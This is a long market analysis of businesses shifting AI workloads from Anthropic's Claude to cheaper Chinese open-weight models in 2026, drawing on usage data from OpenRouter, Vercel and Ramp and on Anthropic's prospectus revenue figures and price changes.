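K3 is too big for most companies to run themselves. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, but all of them have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. Even at four bits per parameter, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about five B300 chips before any of a conversation was stored. A hosting company can keep those chips busy with work from many customers, while a single company has to pay for them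 even when they sit idle at night and on weekends. The choice is much easier for a company with a narrow task, which can use a small model like the Qwen model that Harvey trained, which has 27 billion parameters and fits on one chip.

### Engineering work and cloud support

Connecting software to a new model is often the quickest part of the move. K3 on Microsoft's cloud accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's models, and Amazon Web Services advertises that GLM 4.7 works inside Claude Code.

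Getting equally good results takes longer, because prompts and tools that suit one model may not suit another. Harvey saw this when it ran the Mercor test in its own software instead of Mercor's. Fable 5's score rose by 7.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by 4.2%. If a company has spent a year adjusting its prompts to Claude, a cheaper model will probably look worse in its first test than it really is, and a company less patient than Lindy might give up at that point.

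Before moving any work, a company has to choose a model, where to host it and which uses to begin with, according to Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company Tanium. The company also has to make sure the files it downloads come from a trustworthy source, since they could contain malware.

Large companies prefer to buy through a cloud provider that has already passed their legal and security checks. This was a further difficulty in July, because Amazon's service for renting models, Bedrock, lacked the newer Chinese open-weight models, which had come close to Claude. Bedrock had carried the older DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7 since February, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). The Next Web's report in late July that the three big American clouds did not support the Chinese open-weight models was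 therefore too broad.

Cloud providers filled much of that gap within three months. Microsoft's customers could use K3 through Fireworks by 30 July. Google added GLM-5.2 on 24 August, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on 14 October. It released both as public previews, which may put off cautious buyers. Amazon added K3 on 21 September under a revenue-sharing deal with Moonshot, according to 吕's *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (2026). A company that insists on its usual cloud provider can now get a recent Chinese model, though it may have to wait a month or two after each release.

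### Objections to Chinese models

A company may be happy with a Chinese model and still worry about what its customers will think. Igor Marchal of the research firm Gartner warned that publicly naming a Chinese model at best invites suspicion and at worst damages the company's reputation and causes trouble with procurement. Kaur said the Chinese models tend to perform better, but answered "I don't know" when asked whether Tanium wanted to provide them to its customers.

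Tanium is evaluating Inkling, an open-weight model from the American startup Thinking Machines Lab. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, to generate some of Inkling's early training data. A customer who wants no Chinese involvement at all would therefore have to check how a model was trained as well as who made it.

Cursor disclosed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi only after releasing it, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). On 29 April, two committees of the House of Representatives began investigating Cursor's maker, Anysphere, and Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Qwen "fast and cheap". The committees asked both companies how they had chosen their models and about their contact with the Chinese developers, according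 to Jones's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (2026).

John Moolenaar, who chairs one of the committees, said that Chinese developers could give the two companies' data to the Chinese government, and that the developers' models introduce hidden vulnerabilities (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). The first danger depends on where the model runs. If a company runs Qwen on American machines, Alibaba never receives messages from the company's customers. The second is harder to rule out, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code. The announcement gives no example of such a flaw at either company.

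Political bias worries some buyers less than it worries Congress. Nowlan of SmartBear accepts that a model may carry its makers' biases, but doubts that they affect technical work such as choosing which tool to call next. Bias would matter more in a chatbot that answers travellers' questions about Taiwan.

The committees had held talks with Airbnb and Anysphere by the time they wrote to DoorDash on 31 July, and their tone was milder. They recognised that American companies choose these models because they cost less, allow more customisation and reduce reliance on a few closed providers, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). They also called for stronger American open-weight models, with safeguards for sensitive uses.

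The executive branch posed a greater threat. On 21 July, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions against Moonshot, and the next day the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused it of distilling Fable to build K3. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Sanctions could not remove the weights that Harvey and Cursor had already downloaded, but they could make it illegal to pay Moonshot licence fees or a share of revenue. Amazon evidently accepted the risk, since it began sharing revenue with Moonshot two months after the accusation.

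## How much usage moved

Lindy, Telnyx and Harvey chose to describe what they had done, so their accounts can't show how common such moves were. Several organisations have wider figures, but each sees only part of the market. OpenRouter and Vercel pass their customers' requests to many models and count the tokens. Ramp, an expense platform, sees which AI companies its business customers pay. The research firm IDC asked managers what their companies use.

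Open-weight models went from a small minority to a clear majority of tokens on Vercel within a year. Their share of spending grew much less, and a larger share of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic in October than in July.

### Tokens on OpenRouter and Vercel

In one week of July, Chinese models handled 57% of the tokens that American firms used on OpenRouter, The Next Web reports. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) covers users worldwide, who used 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. Six of the nine most used models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens. The other three were American and handled 19 trillion. Chinese models therefore had at least 53% of the total and American models at least 9%. The remaining 80 trillion tokens went to lower-ranked models, which could come from either country.

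The number of Chinese models among the top models can also rise without anyone leaving an American supplier. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that token use across the whole marketplace grew by 3.6%, or about 6 trillion tokens, in the week of 5 to 11 October. Use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash alone grew by about 15 trillion tokens, so more than half of that growth must have replaced use of other models, probably including older DeepSeek models.

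OpenRouter has also grown much larger. It handled 7.18 trillion tokens in total in the same week of November 2025, and the three American models in this year's top nine now handle more than twice that. American models lost share on OpenRouter even as their use there grew.

Companies use a marketplace like OpenRouter to compare models or switch between them. A company that is happy with Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic or through Amazon, and that usage won't appear in these figures. Yicai Global notes that the figures also leave out models that companies run on their own machines. A count of Chinese models also misses some open-weight ones, such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is one of the three American models in the top nine.

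Vercel's gateway mostly carries requests from software already in use, so its figures should include fewer experiments. DeepSeek's share there rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May, almost entirely because of its two V4 models, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). The share of open-weight models as a whole rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report. By 19 October it had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

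These shares probably understate open-weight use on Vercel, because Vercel counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, and only when those companies serve their own models. Open-weight use among businesses in general is probably much lower than these shares suggest, because a Vercel customer can change models by editing one line of code, while a bank may need months of legal and security checks.

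### From tokens to money

Cheap models have a larger share of usage when it is measured in tokens than when it is measured in spending. For example, if customers use 60 million tokens on cheap models at $1 per million and 40 million on expensive ones at $20 per million, they spend $60 on the cheap models and $800 on the expensive ones. The cheap models then have 60% of the tokens but only about 7% of the spending.

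Cheap open-weight models can gain token share because customers find new work for them or because customers move existing work to them.

| Illustrative case | Cheap tokens | Expensive tokens | Cheap share of tokens | Cheap share of spending | Paid for expensive models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 million | 40 million | 60% | 7% | $800 |
| New work goes to cheap models | 180 million | 40 million | 82% | 18% | $800 |
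| Existing work moves to cheap models | 70 million | 30 million | 70% | 10% | $600 |

A rise in open-weight models' token share doesn't by itself show whether customers moved existing work to them or added new work. Moving existing work raises the share by only ten points but cuts the expensive supplier's revenue by a quarter. Adding new work raises the share more and doesn't reduce that supplier's revenue.

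Vercel also estimates spending. The monthly figures below come from its June report and two other Vercel publications, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

| Month | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Anthropic's share of tokens | Anthropic's share of spending |
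|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | 26% | 61% |
| June | 29% | under 4% | 32% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 30% | 65% |

Up to July, this looks more like new work than a move away from Anthropic. Total spending on the gateway rose by 74% between May and July, and Anthropic had about 65% of it in both months, so spending on Claude also rose by roughly three quarters. Google lost the most share, falling from nearly 40% of tokens in April to 11% in July. Vercel found that most of the share Google lost in July went to DeepSeek.

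The gap between share of tokens and share of spending was widest in coding. In May, DeepSeek handled 49% of the tokens that coding agents used on Vercel but received 4% of the spending, while Anthropic handled 28% of the tokens and received 70% of the spending.

Spending began to shift to open-weight models in July, when their share more than doubled. The increase came from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, with little contribution from DeepSeek. Those two models cost far more than DeepSeek's and can do some of the work that customers used to reserve for closed models. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* that the open-weight share of spending reached 14% in August. The average price of a token on the gateway fell by 23.2% that month, according to Kitson (2026) in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

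Vercel values every request at the developer's published price, so its spending figures are estimates of what customers would pay without discounts. Some customers pay much less. Marty Kausas, chief executive of the customer-support company Pylon, told the Journal that one AI vendor had given Pylon about $1.6 million in free tokens this year, according to The Next Web. If Pylon used those tokens through a gateway like Vercel's, they would count as about $1.6 million of spending.

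OpenRouter's spending figures show the same pattern as Vercel's. In late November, the largest spending category on OpenRouter was writing software to a given plan. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of that spending, more than twice the share of second-place Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026).

### How many businesses took part

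A few heavy users can produce most of a marketplace's tokens, so token share doesn't show how many businesses use open-weight models. In June, open-weight models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in a finished product. The customer count is broader than the token share because it includes open-weight models such as Qwen and models served by other hosts.

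Ramp's figures cover more than 85,000 American businesses. Ramp counts a business as a customer of an AI company if it pays that company anything during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). Anthropic passed OpenAI on this measure for the first time in April, Axios reported. In May it led 41% to 39%, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026).

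Anthropic's lead over OpenAI had widened by July, the month of the Journal's article, when Anthropic had 43.5% and OpenAI 39.7% (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*). In October, 44.8% of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, according to Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

Nearly all of Anthropic's gain since July came in October, when its share rose by 1.1 points. Over August and September together it rose by only about 0.2 points, while OpenAI's rose by about 0.9. This pause came straight after the backlash article, as would be expected if some customers had been put off, but two months of small changes could have many causes, including OpenAI's price cut in August.

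Many businesses pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for AI. The shares that paid Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least half of the businesses that buy AI must have paid both. A company can therefore add a supplier without dropping one, and Ramp's figures would show only the addition.

In July, 6.1% of the businesses that buy AI paid a hosting firm that rents out open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January, according to Ramp. Kharazian wrote at the time that this growth had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. Kharazian also told Kulp that the growth was "marginal but meaningful" and tended to jump when a new Chinese model was in the news.

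A count of paying businesses gives a $20 subscription the same weight as a million-dollar bill. This matters because 1% of Ramp's businesses account for 80% of what its customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. If a few of the biggest spenders moved most of their work elsewhere, the 44.8% figure would hardly change. Spending on Anthropic's tokens grew only 0.5% in October, compared with 2.1% for OpenAI's. But Kharazian also found that the average price of a token had fallen by 21% in a month, so slow growth in spending doesn't mean that customers were using AI less.

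The figures also depend heavily on the sample. In July, Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of what Ramp's customers spent on Anthropic's models. On Vercel, it reached about a fifth of Anthropic's total.

IDC's survey gives a much higher figure for the use of Chinese models than Ramp's payments suggest. It covered 260 decision-makers at American firms with more than 1,000 employees, and The Next Web reported the results in late July. Of those surveyed, 47% said their firm used a Chinese-made model for at least one purpose, and one in five said it did so extensively. Even if IDC had picked the firms at random, a sample of that size would give the 47% a margin of error of about six points.

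Part of the difference comes from what each organisation counts. IDC's 47% includes a firm of 50,000 people even if only one team has tried Qwen. Ramp's 6.1% misses firms that download a model and run it on their own machines, and probably those that rent one through their usual cloud provider. IDC also surveyed only large firms.

Trials don't explain the one in five respondents who reported extensive use, but that figure is hard to reconcile with what the consulting firm PwC was seeing. Scott Likens, its global chief AI engineer, told Kulp in August that open-weight models were among the top three subjects clients raised, but "I don't see it at scale at this point". He had seen some experiments in particular areas. The word "extensive" is open to interpretation, so PwC's observation is a good reason not to read the survey as showing that a fifth of large firms had moved much of their work.

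The research company AlphaSense found that mentions of open models on American companies' earnings calls and at investor meetings in August and September had risen about sixfold in a year, according to 机器之心. Such talk may come well before any large change in use.

### Named companies beside the totals

AT&T is the strongest counterexample to PwC's observation. 机器之心 reports that the company runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and aims to reach 70% within a year. AT&T also trains some of these models on its own data and says they match or beat closed models on certain tasks.

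AT&T handles about 45 billion tokens a day, or 315 billion a week. That is about 0.15% of the tokens that passed through OpenRouter in the third week of November. OpenRouter would need more than 600 customers that each used as many tokens as AT&T to reach that total, so much of its traffic probably comes from users very different from a large American corporation.

The other well-known companies are harder to compare with the totals. Coinbase halved its spending on AI, but part of the saving may have come from using AI more carefully. DoorDash and Airbnb have each named a kind of work they give to a Chinese model without saying how much of their AI use it makes up. Tinder has begun sending some of its ordinary users' requests to open-weight models. Its technology chief, Vinay Kuruvila, thinks the best closed models are already good enough for about 90% of what Tinder does, which leaves little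 reason to pay extra for the next one.

Smartsheet, which makes work-management software, is closer to what PwC described. It mostly uses models from Anthropic and Amazon and is exploring open-weight ones. Its chief executive, Rajeev Singh, told Kulp that most software vendors were probably considering open-weight models as protection against unpredictable token prices.

### Whether customers left Anthropic

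None of these measures tracks customers who leave Anthropic. The closest is a count from OpenRouter, which said in June that more than 500 organisations had switched from closed to open models, according to 智东西. That count covers all closed suppliers, and on Vercel the supplier that lost the most ground was Google, not Anthropic.

Vercel does follow the same teams from one month to the next. Among those that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in five changed at least a quarter of their model mix, and many moved to more expensive models. A quarter of the teams cut their cost per token by more than 30%, while another quarter paid at least 20% more. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that in November Vercel put the half-life of a model at six weeks. At that rate, a company that drops one Claude model may be switching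 to a newer one.

When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, its daily use soon returned to the level before the shutdown, but Vercel found that nine in ten of the teams using it that month had never used it before, and concluded that "the customers were different". Some early users may well have left because of the shutdown, but the high share of new teams doesn't show that they did. Fable 5 had been available for only about four days in June, and many more teams will try a model in a month than in four days. If ten times as many teams used it in July as in June, nine in ten would be new even if every early user had come back.

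Monthly changes in Ramp's shares are net figures. October's rise of 1.1 points is a gain of roughly 900 businesses for Anthropic, which could mean that 1,000 joined and 100 left, or that 3,000 joined and 2,100 left. Telnyx would still count as an Anthropic customer because it pays for Fable.

The data-software company Databricks publishes an index of how many AI suppliers its customers use. The index counts every supplier a company has used since 20 July, so a company that stopped using Claude in August would still count as a Claude user in November.

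Many big companies buy their models through Amazon and Microsoft, so those two could supply much of the missing usage data. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) has not seen either company break down usage into open and closed models. Lambert collects the available figures on open models and calls all of them "incredibly imprecise".

Measuring the shift would require tracking how much the companies that were paying for Claude in March, before Claude Design, have spent each month since on Claude and on other models. The data would need to include purchases through cloud providers and distinguish companies that stopped paying Anthropic from those that moved only part of their work. Thomson Reuters, for instance, announced in August that its own model, built from Alibaba's Qwen, would take over document-review tasks that had run on Claude, Nolan reports. Its technology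 chief, Joel Hron, cited the lower cost and good results of a specialised model. Payment records would not explain why companies moved, so someone would also have to ask them, preferably soon after they decided.

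## What happened to Anthropic's customers and revenue

Anthropic has the payment records that would show which customers left and when. It published some totals from them because companies must disclose their finances before selling shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on 26 October with results up to June. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added results for July to September. The Journal's backlash article came out four weeks into that period, so departures that followed it would first affect that quarter's results.

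Revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter, but growth slowed sharply. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the figures below for the latest two quarters. The earlier figures are totals from Sacra and Fortune (2026) or are derived from them.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | $0.60 billion |
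| October–December 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | $0.66 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | $2.69 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | $6.82 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | $5.40 billion |

Third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, and most of it came from token use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Revenue had grown by 144% in the second quarter, a rate no company of this size could sustain, since another such quarter would have meant $28 billion of revenue in three months. But Anthropic also added $1.4 billion less revenue in the third quarter than in the second, which its size alone doesn't explain.

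The second quarter may also have been unusually good. In April Anthropic moved enterprise customers to usage-based billing and made people who ran outside agents on flat-fee subscriptions pay extra. Both changes would have raised revenue from existing customers once, but neither would have produced a similar increase in the third quarter.

### Price cuts and other explanations

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back would bring third-quarter revenue to $17.56 billion and growth to 52%, so price cuts account for only about 5 of the 97 percentage points by which growth slowed. But they account for about 40% of the $1.4 billion fall in revenue added.

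Both calculations assume that customers would have bought the same number of tokens at the old prices. Some probably used more because the price had dropped. If so, the cuts cost Anthropic less than $600 million. But the figure may not include customers who moved from Fable 5 to a cheaper Claude model. In August, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) described customers using lower-cost alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model. If they switch to Claude Opus 5, Anthropic keeps them as customers but earns half as much per token.

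That leaves about $800 million of the fall in added revenue to explain. The startups in the Journal's reports are too small to account for it unless many others did the same. A startup that moves $4 million a year of work away from Claude lowers quarterly revenue by $1 million, so a fall of that size would take about 800 such startups.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, suggested other causes: the data retention rule for Fable, dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, strong competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a seasonal summer dip. He thought growth would probably pick up again in the fourth quarter.

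Anthropic discusses the data retention problem in its prospectus, on page 49 by Mowshowitz's count. The rule was in force without an exemption for the first two months of the quarter, and Microsoft was not the only large company to react. The Information reported that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen had restricted their use of Anthropic over data fears, in a story whose headline appears in its *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models*. The rule could slow growth by keeping such companies off the most expensive model. It is less likely to have reduced their existing spending, because they could keep using Opus with zero retention. Fable was also only a small part of what Ramp's customers spent on Anthropic's models in July.

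Dislike of the models is harder to test as an explanation. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on sale before the third quarter began, so customers were already using them during Anthropic's fastest growth. Opus 5 arrived on 24 July to mixed reviews. Customers may have tolerated a disappointing Claude model in May, when they had fewer good alternatives, but not in August.

OpenAI offered better alternatives by then. It announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and cut the model's price in August. Astra fits the timing less well because OpenAI announced it on 3 September, only four weeks before the quarter ended. Ramp's figures suggest OpenAI played some role, because they show it gaining customers faster than Anthropic in August and September.

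The table gives little support to the seasonal explanation. If business customers use less AI in summer, growth should recover in the autumn, but in 2025 it slowed further, from 76% in the third quarter to 48% in the fourth. This is weak evidence because it covers only one year, when the company was a tenth of its present size.

The sales lost when Fable 5 was shut down in June don't explain the slowdown either. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* quotes Anthropic as saying it had to disable the model for everyone because a US export-control directive barred all foreign nationals from it. The lost sales were in the second quarter, which if anything made the third quarter's growth look better. Developers who lost confidence in Anthropic because of the shutdown could still have spent less afterwards.

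Some defence contractors stopped using Claude because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk early in 2026. They had to consider their government contracts, whatever they thought of Claude's price or Claude Design, so their departures shouldn't count as part of the move to cheaper models. The departures also don't explain the third quarter well, because the designation came before the quarter in which revenue more than doubled.

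A shortage of computing power may also have limited sales. In the third quarter, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long-term ones. That spending and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic would have had less reason to rent expensive extra machines if customers had been leaving in large numbers. But it also needs machines to train new models, so the spending is only indirect evidence of customer demand.

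### The five largest customers

The prospectus contains one sign that big customers limited their spending. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue over the first nine months of 2026 but only 21% in the third quarter, according to Sacra's summary, which implies a share of about 29% in the first half. Two customers alone provided around a fifth of first-half revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026).

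These percentages allow a rough estimate of what the five spent, assuming that they are the same five throughout and that their share was the same in both of the first two quarters.

| | April–June | July–September | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest customers | $3.4 billion | $3.6 billion | 6% |
| All other customers | $8.2 billion | $13.4 billion | 64% |

By this estimate, the five added about $2 billion of revenue in the second quarter and only about $200 million in the third. The revenue added by all customers fell by less than that, because the others together added slightly more in the third quarter than in the second.

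The published percentages are rounded, and the five customers' share may have changed between the first quarter and the second, so these amounts could be off by several hundred million dollars. Even so, the largest customers' spending probably grew much more slowly than everyone else's.

Sacra reads the falling share as broader adoption, and the strong growth outside the top five supports that. But the figures would look the same if one or two very large customers had moved part of their work elsewhere. Large customers have the most to gain from doing so, because the engineering work costs about the same no matter how many tokens it saves. A coding company with its own model, as Cursor now has, could cut its Claude bill without closing its account. A larger discount for one of the five would also lower its spending, even if it used Claude just as much.

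Based on this estimate, a decision by one of Anthropic's five largest customers could affect revenue more than hundreds of decisions like Lindy's. The startup founders in the Journal's article may have been sincere about their reasons, but they may also have had little effect on Anthropic's revenue. The published figures don't show why the largest customers slowed down.

### What the customer figures leave out

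On 30 September, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months. More than 1,900 of them had passed $1 million, and about 250 had passed $10 million. The 11,900 produced $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue for those 12 months, an average of about $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers produced the rest, an average of roughly $230 each.

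A count based on 12 months of revenue can still include customers that have left. For example, a startup that spent $150,000 on Claude between January and July and then moved everything to DeepSeek would still be among the 11,900 in September, and could stay there for months. Lindy may well be in the count, given how large its Anthropic bill was.

Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier were, as a group, paying about nine times as much as they had then. This figure includes customers who left, counted as paying zero, so growth among those who stayed more than made up for those who left or cut back.

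The number is so high largely because those customers had only begun to use Claude heavily. Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was less than a tenth of what it is now. With a starting figure that small, even serious recent losses would hardly show in the number.

For example, suppose ten customers each paid $1 million in a quarter of 2025, and by July 2026 each was paying $10 million a quarter. Retention is then 1,000%. If one customer leaves in August, the other nine pay $90 million a quarter and retention falls to 900%. Anthropic has lost a tenth of these customers and a tenth of the revenue from them, but retention still looks very high. Retention would also be 900% if all ten stayed but moved a tenth of their work to GLM.

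A more useful figure would compare the same customers' spending in June and September. It would exclude the enormous growth of the previous autumn and spring, so a loss of even a few per cent since July would be visible.

Anthropic's reliance on usage fees also makes partial moves hard to see. About 79% of its revenue in the first nine months came from usage and 21% from subscriptions. If a customer that pays by usage sends half its requests to another model, its bill shrinks but it has nothing to cancel. Some developers still use Anthropic's Claude Code but run it on cheaper models from other companies, including OpenAI, to save money, according to The Information.

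Signed contracts are better evidence that customers meant to stay. Contracted revenue that Anthropic had not yet recorded rose from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September, so businesses were still making new commitments after the backlash article. But the total is less than one quarter's revenue, so most of Anthropic's future sales depend on customers choosing Claude again each month.

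Anthropic may also lose some customers for a reason unrelated to cheaper models, if it enforces its usage policy and commercial terms more strictly. It estimated that customers who broke those rules brought in 5–7% of revenue over the nine months, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

### How Anthropic changed its prices

On 24 July, a few days before the backlash article, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. The table shows the prices that followed, in dollars per million tokens. All figures except those for Fable 5.2 come from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*.

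| Date (2026) | Change | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Anthropic releases Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | $0.50 |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 |
| 10 August | Anthropic makes Sonnet 5's launch price permanent | $2 | $10 | $0.20 |
| 21 August | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol for three months | $4 | $20 | $0.40 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $0.25 |
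| 22 September | Anthropic releases Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 |
| 22 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.20 |
| 29 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.10 |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 |

Opus 5 gave customers a cheaper alternative to Fable. Anthropic cut the price of Fable's cached input by 75% in September but kept its uncached input and output prices the same until November. Woolf estimates that the cut made Fable 70–75% cheaper for coding agents, assuming that cached input makes up nearly all of their bill. An agent that writes a lot of new code would save less.

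Anthropic's largest price cuts came late in the third quarter or after it. Opus 5.5 was on sale for only nine days of the quarter, and Woolf puts its total cost at 40–60% below that of Opus 5. The $600 million therefore reflects little of their effect, and much more will appear in the fourth quarter. Anthropic will need a large increase in usage to make up for the cuts.

Anthropic said Opus 5.5 had a lower price because it needs less computing power to run. That is plausible, and it means the cut may not have reduced Anthropic's profit per token. Competition probably also influenced the decision. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at half the price of Opus 5.5, although Woolf found Sol's performance disappointing until OpenAI replaced it a week later.

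Woolf argues that rivalry between the two companies can't explain a cut as large as 80%, and that open-weight models forced OpenAI to make it. A chart that OpenAI published with the Luna cut supports this, because at its old price Luna would have compared badly with DeepSeek's V4-Pro on quality for the money. If Woolf is right, DeepSeek put pressure on Anthropic partly through OpenAI, and Anthropic's customers paid less as a result even if they never tried an open-weight model.

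Patience makes the same argument more generally, writing that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price." A customer with a credible alternative can ask for a better deal and stay. If Patience is right, the number of companies that left Anthropic understates how much cheap models affected its revenue. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at a conference held by the publication credited both open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI with helping businesses control their costs.

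Some suppliers went further and gave usage away. Pylon received free tokens, but its chief executive did not name the vendor. The free tokens are evidence of strong competition among vendors, but they do not show whether Anthropic was giving usage away.

Anthropic took a hard line on discounts with its biggest buyers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites The Information's report that managers at three software firms said customers that reach their contract limit must negotiate a new agreement or pay more. A supplier desperate to keep large customers would be unlikely to do this. The policy could also encourage customers to send extra work to other suppliers, which would fit the slow growth among the top five.

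Anthropic's longer-term plan is to keep its models ahead of the cheaper ones. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as describing a business that will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up the development of better AI. The investor slide about Harvey's continued need for Opus reflects the same thinking. A startup can train its own model and move most of its tokens away from Anthropic, but it still pays Anthropic for the hardest tasks. Investors could reasonably find that reassuring, but the slide doesn't show how much revenue those tasks bring in. If they make up a tenth of Harvey's work, Anthropic could keep Harvey as a customer and still lose most of Harvey's spending.

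### The listing and the first figures for autumn

Investors bought the shares despite the slowdown. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and the price rose 17% on the first day, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The shares fell below $83 within a week, but Fortune reported that they were about 45% above that price by 4 December.

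A share price that moves this much in two weeks is a poor guide to what customers are doing. It reflects guesses about profits many years away, and Anthropic has made large commitments that depend on those guesses. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion under computing contracts and leases in the 12 months from the end of September. Its third-quarter revenue, repeated for a full year, would come to $67.8 billion, so it needs to keep growing even if no customer leaves.

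The customer counts in the prospectus stop at 30 September. Anthropic left the space for its run-rate revenue blank in the 2 November amendment, so the only October figure is Sacra's estimate of $80 billion at the end of the month, up from $65 billion in July. Patience warns that such figures multiply a single month's revenue by twelve and that AI companies don't all calculate them the same way.

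Combined with the quarterly total, Sacra's estimates suggest that growth slowed in August and September and picked up in October. A run rate of $65 billion in July means revenue of about $5.4 billion that month. That leaves $11.5 billion for August and September, or about $5.8 billion a month, which is only about 6% more than in July. October's revenue works out to about $6.7 billion, 16% above the average of the previous two months.

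The slow months, like the pause in Ramp's figures, could reflect either distrust or OpenAI's price cuts. Distrust alone does not easily explain the recovery. By October Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 and relaxed the retention rule, but it was still selling Claude Design and Claude for Legal. Customers who had wanted a better or cheaper model therefore had a new reason to come back, but those who had left because Anthropic competed with them did not.

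Ramp's data support only part of this account. Among the businesses they cover, Anthropic gained customers again in October, but spending on its tokens hardly grew. If Sacra's October figure is right, most of the new revenue must have come from customers that Ramp's data don't cover, such as the largest companies and those outside the United States.

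## What a customer risks by depending on a closed provider

Many customers complained over the summer that they relied too much on Anthropic, though its revenue kept growing. They were worried about what economists call the hold-up problem. A buyer that spends money fitting its business to one supplier loses most of the benefit of that spending if it leaves. The supplier can then offer worse terms, and the buyer will accept them as long as leaving would cost more.

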